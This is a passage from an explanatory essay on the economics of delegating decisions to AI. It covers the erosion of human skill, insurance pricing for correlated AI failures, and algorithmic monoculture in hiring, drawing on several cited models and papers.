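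In Catrinescu's baseline, the firm has too few seniors from 2032, yet output is only 1.5% lower by 2035 and 9% lower by 2050. Its capacity for work that the AI can't do falls much further, by 41% to 79% over the same period. A board that watched only output would get little warning that it was losing the ability to go back. The dates are uncertain, since nobody has measured how quickly AI absorbs experts' unwritten knowledge. In the US, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with other occupations. But the European Central Bank attributes weak youth employment in the euro area to the business cycle.

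Singh and colleagues ask how much a firm should involve workers who are less capable than its AI. Let *h* be the worker's involvement, from 0 to 1, and *π* the chance that the AI fails:

> next period's skill = skill + (1 − *π*) × [*h*(*φπ* + *γ*) − *γ*] × (AI's capability − skill)

In this model *φ* is the speed of learning and *γ* the speed of forgetting. Skill holds steady when the square bracket is zero:

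> involvement that preserves skill = *γ* / (*φπ* + *γ*)

Workers need to stay more involved to keep their skill when the AI is more reliable, because they get less practice from its failures. With the paper's illustrative values of 0.5 for *φ* and 0.3 for *γ*, a worker needs an involvement of 57% if the AI fails 45% of the time, and 92% if it fails only 5% of the time.

It also makes the firm less willing to pay for workers' skill. The firm does best by bringing each worker up to a target skill level, where the output that a little more skill would add during AI failures equals its cost in wages and lost output today. In the paper's example, the target is about 0.25, half the AI's capability. If the firm expected the AI to fail 30% of the time next period instead of 35%, the same formula would put the target at 0.08. The firm involves the least skilled workers most and lets the skills of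 those already well above the target decline.

### A reserve that lasts until help arrives

Singh and colleagues' firm needs human skill only when the AI fails. Gan and Gan let people contribute while an automated checker is working too, so a better checker reduces what their skill adds every day. Human capability *K* follows a simple equation:

> next period's capability = *q* × current capability + new practice and training

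The fraction *q* is what survives from one period to the next. In a simulation, organisations with three different checkers each chose the amount of practice that minimised their total expected cost:

| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
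| Medium | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the strong checker isn't making a mistake by its own standard, since over a long simulated history it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weak checker. But during interruptions it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0% for the other. These figures come from invented parameters, and the result may not hold if expertise makes the checker more useful instead of less.

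A principal who can't accept such a weak start can set a minimum. Let *K*\* be the capability that people need to catch a chosen share of errors without the checker, and suppose new training takes *L* periods to have an effect. With no training already under way, the organisation needs:

> capability at the start ≥ *K*\* / *q*^(*L* − 1)

If 90% of capability survives each period and training takes four periods, a firm must start with 1.37 times the capability it needs. A shared fault could make training take longer, because all the affected firms would be looking for help at once. If training took eight periods, each firm would have to start with 2.09 times the capability it needs.

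The organisation can measure its capability by planting known errors among correct cases and asking people to find them without the AI. It must also count false alarms, since somebody who rejects everything catches every error. In Gan and Gan's units, catching half the errors with a 5% false-alarm rate requires a capability of 2.46, and catching 90% requires 8.31. In an emergency, the organisation can easily catch more errors without more skill by accepting more false alarms. Raising the rate from 5% to 20% lets the organisation with the strong checker catch 50.6% of errors at the start of an interruption instead of 21.5%.

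Nuclear and aviation regulators already require a minimum amount of practice. A US reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence, and pass an operating test every year. Airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. The amount of practice is easier to measure than whether the practice works. But in 2016, US government inspectors found that although the aviation regulator had encouraged pilots to fly by hand, it was poorly placed to tell how often they did.

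For shared faults, setting a minimum for people's ability to catch errors is more practical than the other two models' rules. Singh and colleagues' rule requires the firm to know how often the AI will fail, which is hard to establish for a rare fault, and Caosun and Aral's model doesn't include breakdowns. A minimum doesn't depend on the failure rate, although the principal still has to decide how much protection is worth paying for. In Gan and Gan's simulation, guaranteeing that people could always catch at least half the errors added nothing to total cost with the weak and medium checkers, and about 15% with the strong one. People can use this ability only once somebody notices that the AI has failed, so the organisation should test the AI on the planted errors too.

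### The cost of keeping a weaker decision-maker

If people make more errors than the AI, letting them make some decisions for practice lowers the average quality of decisions. Singh and colleagues include this loss in their model. In the 1,000-firm example, people err in 3% of cases and the AI in 1%, so a firm that gives people one decision in ten raises its error rate from 1% to 1.2%. At $100,000 per error, the extra errors cost the firm $200 per round, or $40,000 over the 200 rounds that pass on average between shared faults.

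Suppose a shared fault forces the firm to work without the AI until the supplier repairs it. If practised people would err in 3% of cases and unpractised people in 20%, practice saves $17,000 per round of the interruption and pays for itself if the repair takes three rounds or more. If unpractised people would err in only 5% of cases, the interruption would have to last 20 rounds for practice to pay for itself. Whether practice is worth paying for therefore depends on how much skill people lose without it, which nobody has measured for most office work.

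The firm can often avoid the loss of quality by letting people practise on cases where it won't act on their answers. A loan officer can judge an application before seeing the AI's answer, which the bank then acts on, or work through old cases with known outcomes. This takes time but adds no errors. Gan and Gan cite a meta-analysis in which medical training with simulators and deliberate practice did better than traditional clinical training for specific skills. But simulations may leave out unusual cases that turn up in real work, and people may try less hard when nothing is at stake.

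A firm may still underinvest in its workers' skills because trained staff can leave. In Singh and colleagues' model of two competing employers, if workers care little about the skills a job builds, each firm involves them less than a single employer would. One firm may even train workers while the other hires from the same pool. A firm can reasonably plan to hire from that pool if its AI fails alone, but after a shared fault, every firm with the same plan will be hiring at the same time.

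## How insurers price shared failure

An insurer pays for one customer's mistake out of the other customers' premiums, which doesn't work if all the customers make the same mistake. A firm that insures against its AI's errors may therefore have to pay a higher premium if those errors are correlated with other firms' errors, even though the correlation doesn't change the firm's own chance of a loss.

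### What makes a risk insurable

Insurance depends on pooling risks, so that each policyholder has to set aside much less than it would alone. In the 1,000-firm example, a firm that relies on human decision-makers would need $100,000 in reserve to be sure of covering one error. If all 1,000 firms pool their losses, their combined loss averages about $4.5 million in the worst 1% of rounds, or $4,500 per firm.

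Some risks don't suit pooling. In 1982 the Swiss Re actuary Baruch Berliner set out nine criteria for judging whether a risk is insurable, and insurers still use them, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the think tank CSIS. Losses should happen at random, and the insurer should be able to estimate their frequency, average size and maximum size. The insurer shouldn't know much less about the risk than its customers do. Premiums must be adequate, the limits on cover acceptable, and the insurance legal and consistent with public policy. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) condenses the list to six criteria, one of which is that losses are independent.

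A shared model most directly violates the independence criterion. It also raises the largest possible loss from one event, since in version B each new customer adds $100,000 to the cost of a shared fault. And the insurer can't easily estimate how often such a fault will happen, because years may pass without one. Other criteria can still hold, since a shared fault is an accident and a bank that delegates only small loans limits the loss from each error.

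Insurers also know less than their customers about how those customers use AI. This can lead to adverse selection, where the firms with the riskiest AI are most eager to buy cover, and to moral hazard, where firms take less care once they are insured. In 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, applied Berliner's criteria to generative AI and found that the technology failed three outright. Two were the maximum loss and the gap in information. CSIS's descriptions of the third differ, giving it as loss frequency in one place and average loss in another.

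To show how widely losses vary, CSIS lists cases ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, for a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented, to $1.5 billion, for Anthropic's copyright settlement. That range is a poor guide to the losses from a particular delegation. An insurer covering an AI that approves small loans, for example, would face a far narrower range.

Leung and colleagues compared 55 threats from AI with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They conclude that, of the hardest cases, only dependence on a few foundation models is really new to insurers. Another hard case, a company deliberately exaggerating its use of AI, falls under the old rule against insuring intentional acts.

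### Why more customers don't help

An insurer normally makes its average claim more predictable by adding customers. Suppose each round has a chance *q* of a shared fault. Let *μ*₁ be a customer's average claim in a round with the fault and *μ*₀ the average in a round without it.

The average claim across *N* customers varies for two reasons. Within each kind of round, some customers make independent errors and others don't. This part of the variance is divided by *N*, so it disappears as the insurer grows. The average also jumps between *μ*₀ and *μ*₁ depending on whether the fault occurs, and adding customers does nothing to reduce this jump. With probability *q* the average is (1 − *q*)(*μ*₁ − *μ*₀) above its long-run level, and otherwise it is *q*(*μ*₁ − *μ*₀) below. Squaring these distances and weighting them by their probabilities gives the limit that Xu and colleagues prove:

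> variance of the average claim → *q*(1 − *q*)(*μ*₁ − *μ*₀)²

In version B, *q* is 0.5%, *μ*₁ is $100,000 and *μ*₀ is about $500, so the standard deviation of the average claim can never fall below about $7,018:

| Number of firms insured | Standard deviation of the average claim, version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $9,950 | $9,950 |
| 100 | $995 | $7,053 |
| 1,000 | $315 | $7,021 |
| 100,000 | $31 | $7,018 |

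Pooling removes nearly all the risk in version A, but less than a third of the standard deviation in version B. Xu and colleagues also show that if an insurer's assets per customer stay below *μ*₁, its chance of insolvency in a large pool is at least *q*. In version B, an insurer with less than $100,000 in assets per firm will fail whenever the shared fault occurs, no matter how many firms it insures.

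### The price of cover in the 1,000-firm example

To pay claims that exceed its premiums, an insurer needs capital, which is money that investors are prepared to lose. Suppose it holds capital equal to the 1% expected shortfall minus the average loss, and investors charge 6% a year for it. The firms make one round of decisions a year. Leaving out profit and administration, each firm pays its average loss plus its share of the cost of capital:

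| | People | AI, version A | AI, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss per firm | $3,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Capital for all 1,000 firms | $1.5 million | $0.9 million | $50 million |
| Cost of capital per firm | $90 | $55 | $2,980 |
| Price of cover per firm | $3,090 | $1,055 | $3,980 |

A firm that has to insure its decisions should therefore keep people making them in version B, even though the AI's average loss is only a third as large. Most of the price of insuring the AI pays for reserves that the insurer will probably never use.

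Even a premium of $3,980 doesn't buy reliable cover, because the insurer would have only about half of the $100 million it needed if the fault occurred. Holding enough to pay every claim would raise the premium to about $6,900.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If capital cost 4% a year instead of 6%, insured delegation would be slightly cheaper than insured human decisions. The number of rounds matters even more, because investors charge for capital by the year, not by the decision. With weekly rounds, the insurer would need about $199 million of capital, since a bad year could include two or three shared faults. But it could spread the cost of that capital over 52 rounds, so insurance would cost about $1,230 per decision for the AI and $3,010 for people. Insurance is therefore most likely to reverse the choice when firms delegate a few large decisions a year.

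### Reinsurance and other business

An insurer can also pass part of the risk to a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers, or hold it alongside unrelated risks. The same capital can then cover storms, fires and AI faults, which rarely all happen in the same year. If this reduced the capital needed for version B by about 30%, insured delegation would cost the same as insured human decisions.

Different AIs can provide some of this diversification. Suppose one insurer covers several groups of 1,000 firms, each group using a different AI with its own unrelated shared fault, and there is again one round a year:

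| AIs in the insurer's pool | Price of cover per firm, AI | Price of cover per firm, people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,980 | $3,090 |
| 3 | $2,980 | $3,050 |
| 10 | $1,640 | $3,030 |

Delegation is barely worthwhile with three AIs and clearly the better choice with ten. The real market is closer to three, since three providers account for over 80% of deployments. Trout and colleagues elsewhere describe that figure as a share of the market in which businesses pay for direct access to models. This could differ from the share of deployments if some customers spend much more than others.

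The three providers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each offer several models that may fail in different ways. Trout and colleagues note that most developers keep a backup with another provider. A backup helps when a model stops working, but not when the model keeps giving wrong answers that look right. Some weaknesses could also affect every provider, such as a flaw in a protocol that nearly all agents use to connect to other software.

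Insurers can cover an AI mistake that causes many losses if each loss is small enough. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers can't afford an AI provider's mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". But a thousand losses of $100,000 add up to $100 million, and Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to be able to cover AI catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars. Version B is therefore expensive to insure but well within the industry's means.

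It is harder to know whether an insurer's other business is unrelated to AI errors. According to Trout and colleagues, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026 was in "silent coverage", meaning ordinary policies, such as those for professional mistakes or cyberattacks, that may cover an AI's errors without mentioning AI. An insurer that holds such policies and adds one for AI errors may be taking on more of the same risk.

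### Pricing each task from its record

Xu and colleagues, who work at two universities, propose pricing AI risk by the task instead of by the model. In their rule, a firm should deploy an agent when the expected benefit exceeds the premium, the cost of controls and the risk that remains. A model that only reads files for one customer may move money for another, so one price per model would overcharge the first and undercharge the second. Their premium is:

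> premium = (1 + *θ*) × expected claim + *λ* × average claim in the worst 5% of cases

The insurer adds a percentage, *θ*, to the expected claim and charges *λ* for tail risk. It estimates the claims from the customer's assets, the policy terms and the record of the agent's actions. For live work, it would set the terms beforehand and use the record so far to decide when a person should step in.

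In the paper's worked example, a coding agent repairs software and then changes a company's live database without a trial run. The agent's estimated chance of failure is 4.7% while it is only reading files, rises to 22.6% when it changes the database, and ends at 22.1%. A failure would cost $29,200, so the expected loss is $6,453. With *θ* at 5%, *λ* at 0.3 and $50 for administration, the paper's premium is $12,324. That looks too low, because it is based on an average loss of about $18,300 in the worst 5% of cases. If failures happen 22% of the time, all of those cases should be failures costing $29,200, and the formula would give a premium of about $15,600. In either case, an $80 review would pay for itself if it prevented one-fiftieth of the expected loss.

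The formula prices each customer's tail separately, so it gives the same premium in versions A and B of the 1,000-firm example. With the same *θ* and *λ*, that premium would be $7,050 per firm before administrative costs. This is far too much in version A, because pooling removes nearly all of the risk. Xu and colleagues deal with shared faults separately, through limits on cover, exclusions, reinsurance or public support. An insurer can use their method to work out which customers are riskier, but not how much capital it needs for all of them together.

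In a test on 25,000 simulated tasks, charging one price per product missed the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per task, compared with $569 when the price also depended on the customer and the task record. Under the single price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial customers underpaid by up to $55,000. Low-risk customers then left, which raised the price for those who remained.

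The simulation may overstate how well the method works in practice, because it generated each task record from the true chance of failure. The researchers also priced the 1,000 runs of real coding agents that they had used to test their controls. The average error fell by 69% to 99.6% for types of customer they had left out when setting prices. But because the losses were set by rule, this test measures how well the prices match the rules rather than how well they predict claims.

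A human review gives the rules some support. An expert accepted 295 of 300 suggested labels unchanged, though seeing the suggestions first may have made the expert more likely to agree. Reviewers fully endorsed the reasoning behind the estimated loss in only 54% of cases and partly endorsed it in the rest.

Even with accurate prices, the simulated insurer's premiums covered claims and administration in only 24% of periods when *λ* was 0.3, without outside capital or reinsurance. Raising *λ* to 1 increased this to 80%, but reduced the share of tasks for which cover was worth buying from 79% to 52%. Adding reviews and other controls where they paid for themselves brought that share back up to 68%.

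Xu and colleagues restrict the method to agents with a defined role, such as translation or compliance review. The more kinds of action an agent can take, the more comparable records an insurer needs before it can set a price. The decision theorists argue for trusting an AI with one class of decisions rather than with everything, and the need for records gives insurers a practical reason to prefer the same limit.

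### What insurers offered in 2026

Firms could already buy some cover for AI errors in 2026. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold a policy that pays if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level, which protects against model drift, such as a rise in errors when the mix of cases changes. Armilla offers up to $25 million of cover for errors such as invented facts, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million. An AXA XL policy extension covers companies that develop or run their own generative models, but not those that use somebody else's, such as ChatGPT. It would therefore not cover the typical firm in the 1,000-firm example.

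Other insurers were excluding AI from existing policies. Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for US insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. More than 60 insurance groups applied to exclude AI, and state regulators approved over 80% of requests, according to CSIS. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an accusation alone could leave a firm without cover. Insurers don't have to use an approved exclusion, and AIG said it had no plans to use its own. In July, Verisk confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

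The Geneva Association also checked whether eight types of business insurance cover 14 kinds of AI risk. It marked 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded, 9 as limited and 13 as available. Counting combinations overstates the gap in coverage, because a firm needs only one policy to cover a given risk, and some types of insurance aren't meant to cover some risks, as with employment insurance and patent theft.

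Model providers rarely cover the losses that insurers don't. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid over the previous 12 months, and other providers have similar terms. Under these terms, a firm that pays $5,000 a year for a model and loses $100,000 through a shared fault could recover at most $5,000 from the provider. The main exception is copyright, where several providers agree to cover claims against their customers.

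An exclusion for failures of the underlying model matters most to a firm worried about shared faults. Trout and colleagues recommend this exclusion for now because it protects insurers from thousands of claims at once. In version B, with one round a year, a policy that covered only ordinary errors would cost about $540 per firm, compared with $3,090 for people, but the firm would still have an uninsured 0.5% chance of losing $100,000.

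Such an exclusion is also hard to apply. If an AI gives bad financial advice, the cause could be the model, the firm's instructions or the documents the firm supplied. To find out, the insurer may need detailed logs and may have to run the same request on the model alone. Without that evidence, a firm may not know whether it is covered until after the loss.

Several of the people describing this market have a stake in it. Trout and two co-authors work for AIUC, which sells AI insurance and maintains a safety standard for AI agents. Their other co-authors include staff of insurers, brokers, Anthropic and OpenAI. The nonprofit Fathom sponsored the CSIS paper, which recommends a system of independent verifiers that Fathom developed. These interests are a reason for caution about claims that more insurance, standards or verification would speed up AI adoption, though they don't make the facts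 about exclusions wrong.

The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They note that existing policies already pay some claims, and they expect a separate market to develop as it did for cyber insurance. That precedent is only partly reassuring, because cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and Trout and colleagues cite estimates that it still covers only 1% to 10% of losses.

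### Mutuals, catastrophe bonds and public backstops

If ordinary insurers won't cover the largest losses, someone else could. Trout and colleagues suggest a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, for the companies that develop the most advanced models. Nuclear operators set up a similar arrangement after the Three Mile Island accident and combined it with peer inspections. AI developers might be well placed to judge one another's safety, but in a mutual with only a handful of members, each would still bear a large share of any large loss.

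Catastrophe bonds would bring in outside investors, who earn interest in normal years and lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Investors who hold many unrelated assets might accept a lower return than an insurer's shareholders would. They would still need an estimate of how often the disaster happens.

A public backstop is a government promise to pay losses above some level. Suppose a government covered everything above $10 million per round in version B and charged each firm $450 to cover its average cost. With one round a year, private cover for the rest would cost each firm about $860, for a total of about $1,310, far less than for people. The price falls because the government doesn't have to hold capital in advance. Taxpayers would still face a $90 million bill after a shared fault, and if the government underestimated the chance of one, it would subsidise delegation.

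CSIS proposes a layered scheme like the one for US nuclear plants, in which each operator buys private cover, the whole industry pays into a second layer, and the government backs both. For AI, Trout and colleagues sketch a private layer of about $500 million and an industry fund in the low tens of billions. Developers would then lose money before the public did. But the US has only about a hundred reactors, all in known places, while thousands of businesses may use the same AI model, so someone would have to decide which losses came from one fault. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers spent years in court over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to a loss of about $1.4 billion.

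The prospect of a rescue from a backstop gives firms a reason to pick the most popular AI. CSIS ignores this effect when it says a backstop would cost nothing if it never had to pay. A charge that rises with a model's market share could offset this incentive.

### What a premium is evidence of

A high quote for insuring a firm's AI doesn't show that the AI makes more errors than people. The firm's own risk is the same in versions A and B, but with one round a year, its cover costs nearly four times as much in version B. A firm that can bear the loss should still delegate in version B, without insurance. A firm that would go bankrupt, or whose customers insist on insurance, has good reason to keep people. Either firm should compare the AI quote with the cost of cover if people did the same work.

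A high quote may also partly reflect the insurer's uncertainty about how often shared faults happen. If the insurer thought they happened in 1% of rounds instead of 0.5%, the price in version B would rise from $3,980 to about $7,400. A year of weekly rounds without a shared fault can't rule out either figure, so two careful insurers could give very different quotes for the same AI.

Insurers can sometimes judge rare risks well. Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers once estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which proved roughly right, while a government report at the time estimated one per 20,000 years. Those insurers employed engineers and inspected the plants. AI insurers have much less evidence. In a 2025 survey of the Lloyd's insurance market, the organisers said most answers came from "views and opinions rather than data". Trout and colleagues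 want insurers to use tests of each AI system until they have enough claims records. Tests can show that one firm's system makes more ordinary errors than another's, but they are unlikely to reveal a fault that appears once in 200 rounds.

A refusal is even harder to interpret, because the insurer may have found a serious defect or may simply cover too many users of the same model already. A firm should ask which, since a defect is a reason not to delegate, while the insurer's existing exposure matters only if the firm needs the cover. CSIS argues that for many businesses, being unable to insure an activity amounts to a ban. Large companies can sometimes carry on without enough cover. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million while facing claims in the billions, and Anthropic agreed to pay its copyright settlement from its own funds. A small firm can't carry on uninsured if its customers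 demand proof of insurance.

For shared faults, a well-calculated premium improves on the expected-cost rule because it charges each firm for adding to a loss that somebody must be able to pay all at once. It can also give firms a reason to choose a less popular AI, if insurers charge less for one. But the premium reflects only losses that lead to claims. If a bank's AI rejects a good applicant who never learns of the mistake, nobody makes a claim, even if every other bank's AI rejects the same person.

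## When everyone uses the same algorithm

Insurance can give a firm a reason to avoid the most popular AI, because a shared fault in it would produce many claims at once. Competing firms can have a reason to avoid it even if it never has such a fault. If two firms want the same engineer, only one can hire her, and the other has to choose from whoever is left. How well it chooses depends partly on whether it uses the same ranking as its rival. Researchers call it monoculture when all the decision-makers in a field use one algorithm, and polyculture when each uses a different one.

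### Two firms and one shared ranking

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or use an algorithm's ranking. The algorithm is more accurate than either firm's staff, but it gives both firms the same ranking, while the two staffs make independent errors. The firms hire in random order. The first hires the top candidate in its ranking, and the second hires the highest remaining candidate in its ranking.

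Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. In the Mallows model, one of the standard models of imperfect rankings that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. Let that factor be 2 for people and 2.2 for the algorithm. People then put Ann first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The average value of the person a firm hires is:

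| | The other firm uses people | The other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses people | 1.241 | 1.227 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 1.282 | 1.239 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. So both use it and get 1.239, slightly less than the 1.241 they would get if neither used it. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road slows every driver down.

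The algorithm's advantage disappears because two firms using the same ranking hire its top two candidates. Neither hires Ann if the algorithm ranks her last, which happens 12.4% of the time. If each firm relies on its own staff instead, both pass her over 11.6% of the time. The firms do best together when one uses the algorithm and the other uses people, which lowers the figure to 10.6%. But the firm using people would do better for itself by switching to the algorithm.

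The loss here is only 0.2%, and it occurs only when the algorithm's accuracy is in a narrow range. If the algorithm put Ann first less than about 59.3% of the time, a firm whose rival used it would do better to keep using people. If it put her first more than about 60.5% of the time, both firms would be better off sharing it than both using people. The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples are also small. In one with three candidates, the firms lose about 4%. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. The result can be much worse if some candidates would cost a firm more than they produce, since the total value of the hires can then go from positive to negative.

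Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate people are, some more accurate algorithm will set this trap if two conditions hold:

1. When two independent, equally accurate rankings have different candidates at the top, the top candidate on either list is better on average than the second candidate on that list.
2. A firm that hires second and relies on people does better on average if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

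Under the first condition, a committee filling two posts should hire its favourite and then rank the remaining candidates afresh, instead of hiring its runner-up. The Mallows model always meets both conditions, as do rankings of three candidates with bell-curve errors. But the conditions can fail. With 15 candidates and errors from a distribution with somewhat fatter tails, Kleinberg and Raghavan found a case where a firm would do better to share its rival's ranking than to use an independent one of the same accuracy. In the also standard Plackett–Luce model, a firm's best choice doesn't depend on its rival's, and every firm should use the most accurate ranking it can get.

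### Many firms

With many firms, the difference between monoculture and polyculture can be far larger. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) studies a market with more applicants than posts. Each firm sees an applicant's true value plus some random error. Under monoculture, all firms make the same error about an applicant, while under polyculture each firm makes its own. Every firm makes offers to applicants who score above a cutoff, which settles at the level that just fills the posts.

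Under polyculture, an applicant therefore gets a job if her best score across firms clears the cutoff. *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2024) shows that how well this selects people depends on how the errors are distributed.

Suppose half the applicants are strong, with a value of 1, half are weak, with a value of 0, and there are posts for half of them. In the light-tailed case, each error is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2.4. In the heavy-tailed case, errors follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and *k* = 1.5. The chances of getting a job are:

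| | Light tail: strong | Light tail: weak | Heavy tail: strong | Heavy tail: weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One algorithm, any number of firms | 71% | 29% | 71% | 29% |
| 10 firms, each with its own | over 99% | under 1% | 54% | 46% |
| 100 firms, each with its own | nearly 100% | nearly 0% | 51% | 49% |

With a light tail, almost everyone who applies to 100 firms gets an error close to 2.4 from at least one of them. Because these errors are nearly equal, the strong applicants still come out ahead. With a heavy tail, an applicant's best score comes from the firm that overestimated her most, and a difference of 1 in true value hardly matters. Peng and Garg prove that in large markets, independent algorithms pick almost exactly the best applicants if errors are light-tailed, and do no better than choosing at random if they are heavy-tailed. In their simulations, adding firms makes little difference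 when the tail is between the two, as with exponential errors.

So polyculture is better only if no algorithm is likely to overrate somebody enormously. An AI that sometimes believes a forged CV might do that, and if 100 firms use 100 such AIs, one of the firms will probably hire the forger.

The results also assume that errors are independent. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) considers this implausible for people as well as for algorithms. Hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents, and algorithms learn from overlapping data. Different AI models often give the same wrong answer, so firms that each chose a different model would probably gain much less than the table suggests.

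Applicants may see monoculture differently from firms. Under monoculture, anyone who clears one firm's cutoff clears them all, so everyone who gets a job gets it at their favourite firm. On average, this makes applicants in the 2023 model better off, although some strong ones become more likely to get no job at all. Sending more applications doesn't help under monoculture, whereas under polyculture each one is another chance of a lucky score. Polyculture therefore favours people who can afford to apply widely. In US college admissions in 2021–22, students who sent 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

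### A limit on the harm

Firms in Peng and Garg's monoculture cannot choose their algorithm. Firms that can choose will stop using the shared one once it serves them badly enough, which limits the damage. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2025) prove that the price of anarchy is at most 2, for any number of firms and any mixture of shared and private rankings. (The 2021 paper is by Jon Kleinberg.) The price of anarchy is the total value of the hires under the best possible set of choices, divided by the total in the worst equilibrium, where no firm can gain by changing its own choice.

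The proof starts with the people firms would hire under the best set of choices. In the equilibrium, rivals may have hired some of them before a firm's turn comes. If the people rivals hired first account for at least half of the best total, the equilibrium is worth at least half of it too, because they all have jobs there. If they account for less than half, the firms could get more than half of the best total by switching, one at a time, to the rankings they would use under the best set of choices. No firm gains by switching in an equilibrium, so the firms must already be getting at least that much.

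The ratio can come close to 2. Suppose one candidate is worth 1, another is worth almost as much, and all the others are worth nothing. One shared ranking always puts the best candidate first and orders everyone else at random. Another always ranks both good candidates high enough to be hired, but in random positions. The firms would do best collectively if they all used the second ranking. But each firm prefers the first ranking, because the firm that chooses first is then sure to get the best candidate. As a result, the other good candidate is almost never hired. Both rankings are shared, so the loss in this case comes from firms pursuing their own interests and not from a lack of independent judgement.

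In the example with Ann, Ben and Cat, the ratio is only 1.01. Kleinberg and colleagues find the general result reassuring, but a guarantee of at least half the possible value would not reassure most employers. It also has conditions. For any two candidates, a ranking must be at least as likely to put them in the right order as in the wrong one, whatever it does with everybody else. If a ranking can violate this without limit, for instance because it is biased against a group, the ratio can grow in proportion to the number of firms. If the right order is always at least 1 − *δ* times as likely as the wrong one, the bound becomes:

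> price of anarchy ≤ 1 + 1 / (1 − *δ*)²

That is about 2.6 when *δ* is 0.2 and 5 when *δ* is 0.5. The bound also requires that no hire has negative value. A bank's bad loans and a firm's $100,000 errors do have negative value, so the bound doesn't cover them.

Hedden and Raghavan rely on this result when they argue that market forces will limit monoculture. If every firm uses one algorithm, a firm that finds new information can hire good people whom the others overlook. This works only if firms notice the opportunity and act on it, which they may not do if they also delegate their strategy to an AI. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes an experiment by Ballestero, Hosseini, Khanna and Shorrer in which people chose differently from one another when the payoffs rewarded it, while language models' choices stayed about as similar as before.

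### Shutting the same people out

The best-known objection to monoculture is that it could exclude a person from a whole field of work. In 2022 the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman warned of "algorithmic leviathans" that could do this. Rishi Bommasani, Creel and others added in a paper that year that monoculture could "reinscribe social hierarchy". Critics cite the case of Kyle Behm, whom employer after employer turned down. He eventually learned that they were all using the same hiring algorithm, which seems to have marked him down because of his mental health.

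Creel argues that people whom every firm screens out could reasonably reject the whole system if a cheap alternative would exclude fewer people. She prefers that each firm add some randomness to its screening.

Hedden and Raghavan, one of whom co-wrote the 2021 paper on monoculture's costs, reply that with a fixed number of jobs, the same number of people end up without one under monoculture as under polyculture. Even when firms share a ranking, a candidate rejected by one can be hired by another, because the runner-up at the first firm is the top remaining candidate at the second. With three candidates, two firms and no information about the algorithms, each candidate has a one in three chance of getting no job. A given candidate gets no job in 2 of the 6 possible rankings under monoculture, and in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings under polyculture.

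Monoculture could still exclude different people than polyculture would, and critics worry that they will all come from one group. One algorithm seems far more likely to be biased against a group than all 90 are. But under polyculture, a candidate can miss out even if no algorithm ranks her near the bottom. If each firm has one post and a different favourite, she could come second on all 90 lists and get no job. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that the risk to a group depends on the kind of bias. Monoculture is certain to exclude an entire group if every available algorithm puts one group or another at the very bottom, but if no algorithm is that extreme, only polyculture could exclude an entire group.

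They give a similar answer to the worry that the same people will be out of work year after year. Suppose two firms each hire one person, and one ranks three candidates A, B, C while the other ranks them C, B, A. B gets no job, and still gets none if both firms reverse their lists the next year. With a shared algorithm, the candidate ranked last misses out, so ranking someone else last the next year would change who goes without a job.

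These replies are convincing if the number of places is fixed, but that number may vary in at least two ways.

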